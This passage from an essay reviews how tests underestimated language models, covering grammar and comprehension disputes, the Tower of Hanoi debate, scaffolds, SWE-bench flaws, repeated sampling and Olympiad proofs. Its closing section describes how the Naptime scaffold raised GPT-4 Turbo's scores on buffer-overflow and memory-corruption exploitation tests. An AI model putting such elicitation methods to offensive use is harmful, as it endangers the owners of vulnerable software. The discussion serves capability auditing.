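The settings mattered too. One commenter, using text-davinci-002 at its default settings, got "yo be real" in reply to a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents. Another generated twenty answers to each question and kept the one the model rated most probable. This improved the answers considerably. For example, the model now replied that there was no record of Galileo visiting San Marino. But it did worse on one question, whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had earlier answered correctly and now rejected as nonsense.

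This case is mixed. Hofstadter's article named the model only as GPT-3, so the retests may have used a different version. The instruction also made the task easier. Still, the replies show that GPT-3 gave confident answers partly because it was asked as if every question were sensible. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without special instructions, but it was a newer model.

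### Nested sentences

Anecdotes like these are easy to dispute, but linguists had meanwhile been running controlled experiments, many on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." This sentence contains one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") inside another ("keys" and "are"). Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky consider the ability to nest phrases this way, called recursion, a defining feature of human language.

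In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They gave each model the sentence up to a verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms. In short sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red", the largest model made almost no errors. They then tested longer sentences, with a phrase like "near the cabinet" added after "man". When the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular ("The keys that the man near the cabinets…"), all four models preferred "hold" to the correct "holds" more often than not, which is worse than guessing.

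The failure was narrower than the title suggests. It affected the inner verb in one combination of singular and plural nouns, and the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though its subject was further away. The human results came from an earlier experiment on Italian sentences, in which people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but did better than chance.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the test sentence (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). He therefore put several complete example sentences before each test sentence, which was still much less preparation than the people had been given. With these examples, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, made fewer errors than the people had,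 even in the hardest condition. It also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people (Millière and Rathkopf 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*).

Lampinen also re-examined the human data. People seem to have performed near chance the first few times they encountered the difficult sentences, even after their training. So part of the apparent difference between people and models came from practice that the people had and the models did not.

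The examples are unlikely to have taught Chinchilla the pattern, because a handful of sentences is very little from which to learn English agreement, and copying doesn't easily explain its success on deeper nesting. However, Chinchilla had about 47 times as many weights as the largest GPT-2, so its success doesn't show what GPT-2 would have done with the same examples. Size alone probably wasn't the remedy, since Millière points out that GPT-3, which was larger still, also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition when researchers tested it for BIG-Bench. Lampinen refuted the general claim that models of this type can't handle such sentences, but left open whether Lakretz and colleagues had underestimated the models they tested.

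### Asking about grammar and measuring it

The next dispute did involve a retest of the same models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct in English. They asked the models about each sentence ten times and put the same question to 80 native speakers.

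The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Since half of the sentences were grammatical, the models must have accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 67% of the ungrammatical ones. They also changed their answers when asked again. People did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to the rules that the ungrammatical sentences broke.

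Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. Speakers can form correct sentences without being able to explain grammar, and the question tested whether the models knew what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether they knew the grammar. Their alternative was to measure the probability that a model gives to the sentence itself. The log-probability of a whole sentence is a sum over its tokens:

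log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

They paired each sentence in the original test with a new one that differed only in the feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability, so guessing would again score 50%.

On this measure the models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight types of sentence. The exception was a kind of nested sentence on which people were below chance too, at 47.1%. The more improbable a sentence was relative to its partner under text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. Hu and colleagues also doubted some of the official answers. The original test counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the native speakers accepted sentences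 of that type.

Then they repeated the question with the exact wording that the human participants had seen, which said to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 still performed near chance.

The claim that these models could not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences was clearly an underestimate. The same models did so once someone measured their probabilities, which was already a standard method in the field. The claim that they answered questions about grammar badly held up, and someone who wanted a proofreader in 2022 would have found the original result more useful than the reply.

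Dentella and her colleagues objected that nobody can read such probabilities off a person, so the new comparison was also unequal. They also argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, regardless of whether it is more probable than the sentence it is paired with. Millière replies that the comparison still shows whether a model is sensitive to the rule, which was the point in dispute. Dentella, Günther and Leivada found in a 2024 follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, that GPT-4 was more accurate than people overall, at 80% against 76%. They attributed its lead entirely to its performance on the grammatical sentences, and still maintained that larger models do not understand language as well as people do.

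*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) had already shown that the gap between asking a model a question and measuring its probabilities is general. The paper compared the two methods on six models, from a small open one with 80 million weights to text-davinci-003. In one test, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". In others, they had to complete a sentence or choose the grammatical one of a pair. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best score, and the less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with the measured probabilities.

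Some of the larger models were exceptions and did relatively well when asked about the archer sentences. Hu and Levy tried only three styles of question and gave no worked examples, though examples might have closed part of the gap. They claim only that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

They were arguing partly against the linguist Roni Katzir, who held that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models. Katzir reasoned that a tired person may make a mistake and later correct it, but more time and resources don't help a model, so its failures show what it lacks. Chain of thought is a problem for that view because it improves a model's answers without changing its weights.

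Outsiders can't always measure a model's token probabilities directly, which is the better method. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Anyone who can see only a commercial model's written answers may have to use the method that gives lower results.

The second round of the dispute was about comprehension, and the retest changed the human side of the comparison. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues asked seven models questions about short passages. One passage said that Flavia and Jack avoided Mary and that Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia, and the question was whether Franck avoided anyone. People averaged 90% accuracy, better than the models.

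Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that the original participants had reread the passage. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Those who could reread scored 85.2%. Those who could not scored 73.0%, less than the open model Falcon (76%), GPT-4 (81%) and OpenAI's newer o1, which answered every item correctly.

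The 73% figure is weak evidence that the older models matched people. A language model has the whole passage available while it answers, so people who can reread are the closer comparison, and they still beat GPT-4. The stronger evidence is that Llama-2-70B, which was in the original test, gave the expected answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. Goldberg and colleagues also judged that the original study had marked a quarter of the models' longer answers too harshly or incorrectly. Some items asked whether a person who had kissed someone had been kissed in return, and both people and models tended to miss the required answer, "no".

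### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025 the argument had moved from grammar to reasoning. In June, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They worried that models had seen the answers to common mathematics tests, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time.

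The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy versions, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, all of them failed every time, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly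 helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of fundamental limits in how such models reason.

The first widely read rebuttal appeared within days under the title *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen had written it with the AI model Claude Opus, which he listed as first author. It made three main objections:

- The longer solutions did not fit within the models' output limits.
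- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.
- Models that failed to list the moves for a large tower could write a short program that printed them.

The first objection was based on a mistake. The rebuttal estimated the length of an answer at about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, as if a model had to rewrite the full list after every move. For eight disks that is about 325,000 tokens, far above Claude's limit of 64,000. But the models had to list the moves only once. At roughly ten tokens a move, eight disks need about 2,600 tokens, and the list alone would not exceed the limit until there were 13 disks, long after the collapse. Lawsen later said he had meant the piece as a joke and acknowledged that it contained errors.

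A related and stronger complaint is that the checking program counted it as a failure when some models described the method, wrote that the full list would be very long, and stopped. By the definition used earlier, such an output was not directed at the task, so it is poor evidence about whether the model could have completed the task.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and a rule limits who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, yet the study scored the models as failing those versions. Excluding those versions doesn't remove every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

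The third objection shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand, which is what Apple measured.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A model began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they had it solve the puzzle in stages so that no single answer was long. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four places lets any number of pairs cross by repeating a short pattern. Still, it means the river crossing is no longer evidence of a general collapse.

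The Tower of Hanoi result therefore survived, but it may mean less than Apple's researchers thought. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one error ruins the list. It will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. Because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the shrinking amount of reasoning. Apple also didn't test people, and few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error.

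In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released before Apple's study but that Apple had not tested. Their program gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one had come up sufficiently more often than the others. Because the program also did the bookkeeping, the success belongs to the combined system. Apple's researchers were right that the models could not write out long solutions in one go, but they were wrong to treat that as a measure of how complex a problem such models can help to solve.

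### A failure that better prompts did not remove

In September 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question that starts from B. They called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who her son is.

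Tests on celebrities alone would not have been conclusive, because far more text starts with Tom Cruise than with his mother. So Berglund and colleagues invented people, such as a film director named Daphne Barrington, and trained GPT-3 further on statements about them. When questions followed the order of the training text, GPT-3 answered 50% correctly if they gave the name and asked for the description, and 97% if they gave the description and asked for the name. When questions reversed the order, its accuracy was close to zero in both cases.

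Many of the objections in this section do not apply to that experiment. Berglund and colleagues varied the wording of the facts, the training settings and the size of the model, and they found the same failure in Meta's Llama models. Most importantly, they measured probabilities as well as answers, and found that after training the correct name was no more probable than a random one. In the grammar dispute, by contrast, the knowledge had been visible in the probabilities all along.

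"The Reversal Curse" also claimed less than most of the critics did, since it did not conclude that language models can't reason backwards. If the statement about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, a model can easily answer in either direction. The failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights, and it fits the way models are trained, which is to predict later words from earlier ones. A model that reasons at length might still find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, but that uses the direction it had learned.

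Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta found a remedy in 2024 by training models on reversed text as well as normal text. This produces a different model with different weights, so it does not refute what Berglund and colleagues found about the models they tested.

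## Tools, agent programs and repeated attempts, 2023 to 2026

The program that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with GPT-4.1 mini is an example of a scaffold, a program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or find out whether its code runs. A scaffold turns some of that text into actions by repeating a short loop:

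1. The program sends the model the task, a list of commands it can use, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the longer record back, and the loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

The loop matters most when the model makes a mistake. When someone asks a chatbot to fix a bug, it gives a single answer, and a small error in that answer means the attempt has failed. In a loop, a model with the same weights can run the code, read the error message and correct the line.

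### A common unit for cheap improvements

By late 2023 researchers had published many techniques of this kind, each with results on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed them under the name post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its main training. They distinguished five kinds:

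- Tools: teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: few-shot examples and chain of thought.
- Scaffolding: programs that split up a task, store notes or pass work between copies of a model.
- Solution choice: generating many answers and choosing which to submit.
- Data: further training on a small amount of better or more specialised material.

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are not worth the same as ten extra points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

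compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would take to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement.

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights beat the full model, with 175 billion, when only the smaller model was given solved examples in its prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the full model took about 26 times as much training compute. Adding examples therefore helped at least as much on SuperGLUE as a 26-fold increase in training compute. On two other tests, it helped only about as much as a twofold increase.

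| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual and mathematical questions | 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE | none | 5 to 50 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80 |
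| A verifier that picks one of 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training a model on its own correct solutions to coding puzzles | over 22 on coding puzzles | 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Running costs sometimes rose a hundredfold, which matters to a company with millions of users but hardly to someone who needs a result once.

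The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores instead of running their own experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Some comparisons also used a weak baseline. For example, Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made chain of thought look more valuable than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with newer models, they got smaller gains.

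A deeper problem comes from the way the measure converts points into compute. Where no direct comparison exists, the conversion relies on the same kind of straight-line trend as the GSM8K and MATH extrapolations, with training compute in place of model size:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, with perhaps ten times the training compute. At that rate, the gain from LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. This estimate relies on a trend with only two data points. The method also gives very large results on tests where extra compute barely helps, because the divisor is then close to zero. It valued Minerva's further training and majority voting at a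 factor of 1.2 million on the MATH problems, mostly because ordinary scaling improved scores so little there.

The measure also cannot be applied to many agents, because no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web. A large gain on one test may not carry over to another. Toolformer, for example, had access to a translation system but did not get significantly better at translation. The review supports the more modest claim that cheap techniques have often improved particular skills as much as training with ten or a hundred times the compute would have.

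### What remains after the developer's own training

These estimates do not show how much an outsider can still improve a model after its developer has trained it to follow instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this in March 2024 with several versions of GPT-4. It assembled 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and questions that required web research.

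METR first tested GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, using a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code. The model completed 5% of the tasks. In the same scaffold, the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. OpenAI's further training improved the results about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 improved those of METR's best agent.

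METR then tried to get a better score from the June version by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by reworking the prompts. It also trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

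METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The measurement could be off in either direction. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% starting point may be too low. They also chose tasks that agents of that period had some chance of completing, which tends to exaggerate differences. But they could train the models only through OpenAI's public interface and did not try obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations, so others could have added at least as much as this team did in its limited time.

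### The same models on SWE-bench

Many teams worked on SWE-bench, a test of practical programming. To create it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. For each one, a model must change the project's code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96%, and they concluded that leading models could resolve only the simplest issues.

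None of those models could explore the code. The projects average 438,000 lines, far more than fits into a prompt, so a keyword search selected some files and the model wrote its whole fix in one go. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that human programmers had changed, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the problems. When they also kept only the lines around the human fix, it solved 5.9%. They recognised that such problems call for models that can run code and see what happens, but they did not include one in their first results.

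Several of the same researchers then built a scaffold for the purpose, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models short commands for finding, viewing and editing files, and let them run the project's code. They tested it with two models that already had scores from the older method.

| Model | Keyword search and one answer | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
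| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

The older method underestimated both models and ranked them in the wrong order for anyone planning to use them as agents. The new setup cost more, at $1.59 per solved problem for GPT-4 Turbo compared with $0.13 with the older method, but that is still very little for a repaired bug.

On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% with the keyword search, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% with SWE-agent. Most of the gain came from adding the loop. SWE-agent's better tools added the other seven points, which is close to the eight that METR gained from a starting point that already had a loop. METR's modest result and SWE-agent's nearly tenfold improvement are therefore compatible.

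Small design choices also changed the score. SWE-agent shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and its score fell from 18% to 12.7% when it showed whole files instead. A search command that showed one match at a time lowered the score to 12%, below the 15.7% that GPT-4 Turbo achieved with no special search command. The model kept going to the next match until it had used up its budget. A tester who adds a badly designed tool can therefore get a lower score than one who adds nothing.

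OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. Any single GPT-4 score on this test therefore mostly reflected the scaffold used.

OpenAI had also found that many of the problems were unfair. In one, the bug report described a program that ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the fix to print a specific warning word for word, but the report didn't mention any warning. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the problems and discarded 68.3% of those reviewed. The standard was deliberately strict, and an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to discard a problem. On the 500 problems that OpenAI kept, called SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% with the best available scaffold, compared with 16% on the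 original set.

Some of that increase came from an easier mix of problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if correct answers to the discarded problems had been marked wrong. Better elicitation could not fix this kind of underestimate, because no prompt or tool can help a model guess the exact wording of a warning.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the clean-up left many faulty problems in the test. Engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole test. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so these faults may have caused most of the remaining failures.

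The same audit found an error in the opposite direction, which made scores on SWE-bench Verified too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and both it and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later found faults in roughly 30% of its 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

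### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A tester can also change the result without any new tools, by letting the model try again. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

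If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing 250 times in a row is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. A model that would almost certainly fail a single attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 250. This only works if the attempts differ, and at a temperature of zero the model would, in principle, give the same answer every time.

It would be a mistake to apply the formula to an average score on a test, because tasks differ in difficulty. Consider three tests on which a model averages 1% on the first attempt:

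- If it has a 1% chance on every task, it will solve about 92% of them within 250 attempts.
- If it has a 10% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the others, it will level off at 10%.
- If it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, it will stay at 1% forever.

For a given average, uneven difficulty can only lower the benefit of trying again.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, measured how the share of problems a model solves changes with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have been enough to solve 97% of them, so the problems clearly varied a lot in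 difficulty.

The curves in that paper often rise by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. This makes sense if the tasks vary widely in difficulty. A task with a success chance of p usually takes around 1/p attempts to solve, so going from 10 attempts to 100 mainly adds tasks with chances between 10% and 1%, and going from 100 to 1,000 mainly adds those between 1% and 0.1%.

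AlphaCode, an older DeepMind system for programming contests, wrote many candidate programs and discarded those that failed the problem's sample tests. Davidson and colleagues noted that a version with 300 million weights did better with a million candidates than a version with 9 billion weights did with a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

These gains are usable only where someone can check the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* reached its 56% figure by counting a problem as solved if any of 250 proposed fixes passed the hidden tests. A programmer without those tests would have no quick way to find the right fix among the 250. On mathematics problems in the same paper, Meta's Llama 3 models produced a correct answer at least once for over 95% of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. But when the final answer was the most common one,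 or was chosen using another model's scores, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

An imperfect check becomes much less useful when successes are rare. If a model is right 1% of the time, and a checker approves every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the approved answers will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. A computer intruder, by contrast, usually learns at once whether an attempt has worked, which makes repeated attempts important in security testing.

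### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that language models did badly because they mostly reuse patterns from their training and cannot adapt to a new problem. Given the puzzles directly, GPT-4o solved 9% of a public set.

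In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, got the same model, GPT-4o, to 50% on public test puzzles. He had it write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule, rather than produce the finished grid directly. He then ran the programs on the example pairs, and those that reproduced the examples were probably right. Greenblatt also wrote long worked examples, described the grids in text because the model was poor at reading images of them, and had it revise its most promising programs. On the organisers' unpublished puzzles, his method scored 43%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone.

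This case nearly meets the conditions for a clean underestimate, since GPT-4o was available to anyone and its weights never changed. But the solution included a good deal of Greenblatt's own work. Chollet responded that he had long recommended using a model to guide a search through programs, and he could fairly say that the search did what the model alone could not. The result leaves his view of unaided models largely intact. Still, it shows that a person with a modest budget could get GPT-4o to solve about half of the puzzles, which there was no reason to expect from its direct score.

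### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Greenblatt could test a program by running it, but a written proof cannot be tested that way. In July 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, gave several models the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and submit the best. In MathArena's report, titled "Not Even Bronze", Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points.

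Within days, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported correct solutions to five of the six problems from the same model. Full marks on five problems would have been exactly enough for a gold medal. Their explanation for the low scores was a limit on how long the model could think. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning at a time, and it nearly always used them all before it had finished an Olympiad problem. They divided the work into stages, each with a new allowance:

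1. The model writes several solutions, under instructions to be rigorous and to admit gaps.
2. It reviews each solution and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate run, the model acts as an examiner and lists errors and unjustified steps.
4. It checks that list for false alarms and then revises the solution.
5. The program repeats the examination and revision, and accepts a solution only if it passes five examinations.

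At first, Huang and Yang suggested that the model use induction for the first problem and analytic geometry for the second. Both are standard methods, but knowing which one to use gives a contestant a real advantage. When they later removed these hints and changed nothing else, the model still solved both problems, though it needed more computation. It never solved the sixth problem.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Huang and Yang looked for one successful proof per problem and selected the proofs they published. MathArena made a better comparison by running their published code on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the procedure, which would have moved it from 92nd to third place among 434 human contestants. The model, problems and examiners were the same in both cases, and nobody supplied hints. The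 elicitation gap was 37 points, even though Google had already trained the model to reason at length.

Not everyone concluded from the low scores that the models were weak. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* described MathArena's Olympiad results as respectable. In March 2025, when every model did badly on the American Olympiad, its author had looked at how the models failed as well as how often, and had written that o3-mini and similar models seemed to have much of what the problems required. Google's Deep Think later solved one of the hardest of those problems, though it was a different system.

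### Has the elicitation gap shrunk?

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models by reinforcement learning inside loops like the ones above, rewarding them when the code works or the task succeeds. This training involves searching files, reading error messages and trying again. Many features of SWE-agent existed to make up for the lack of such training, so they should matter less now, just as telling a model to think step by step matters less.

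To compare models directly, SWE-bench now runs all of them in the same minimal loop, with a command line and no special tools. In 2023 a bare setup made every model look nearly useless, but a simple loop is now enough to distinguish strong models. This fits METR's 2024 measurement, in which most of the improvement came from OpenAI's training. Using the same setup for every model makes the comparison fair, though it does not show how much a better scaffold would add.

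In the university competition, by contrast, a reasoning model gained 37 points from a procedure that two outsiders had written. Some products may now have similar procedures built in. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models working behind one interface, and explains that companies use additional models to deal with answers in which a basic model gives up or invents something. Buyers of that product get much of the benefit automatically, but someone who tests a basic model without those additions could still underestimate what it can do.

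How much a scaffold helps probably also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore reward success automatically. In those areas, models are most likely to have already learned in training what a scaffold would otherwise provide. Models have had less practice in other areas, so testers may have more room to improve their performance.

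METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows why that is hard to establish. It found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's tests now include tasks that should take people far longer than its original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks raise the cost of paying people for a comparison or running a model hundreds of times in different scaffolds.

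METR also included work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

These failures may well reflect a real weakness, but they are harder to interpret than a failure on SWE-bench because an expert has to judge every design by hand. A program can test 250 bug fixes overnight. If a model has a 1% chance of designing a useful test, someone at METR would have to read about 70 designs to have a 50% chance of seeing one. Repeating METR's 2024 experiment on a current model would show how much scaffolds still add in programming. But for work that only experts can judge, even a careful tester may be unable to review enough attempts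 to tell a rare ability from an absent one.

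## Cybersecurity tests that scored too low, 2024 to 2026

Security tests are easier to score than METR's open-ended research tasks, because a program can usually check whether a model has found a flaw. But a score that is too low does more harm in security testing, since many of the tests are capability audits, meant to establish whether a system can do something dangerous.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

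In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a set of security tests for language models. They generated short programs, each with a known flaw, and asked models for an input that would trigger it. They wanted to track progress because a breakthrough could matter for security policy. No model did well, and most scored zero on several kinds of test. They concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

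Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Models had to answer immediately in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. They also could not run the program to test and revise their guesses, as human researchers do.

Project Naptime was a scaffold that let a model work in the same way. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking. It got up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each.

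With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's "buffer overflow" tests rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, it rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the memory corruption tests had an easy, unintended solution. They removed it and reran those tests, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55.

They also ran the model in several intermediate setups, which show where the gain came from:

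| GPT-4 Turbo's setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's setup, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Meta's setup, 20 attempts | 0.20 | – |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, one attempt | – | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, 20 attempts | – | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, each worth half marks, so the score would probably have levelled off around 0.50 with more attempts.

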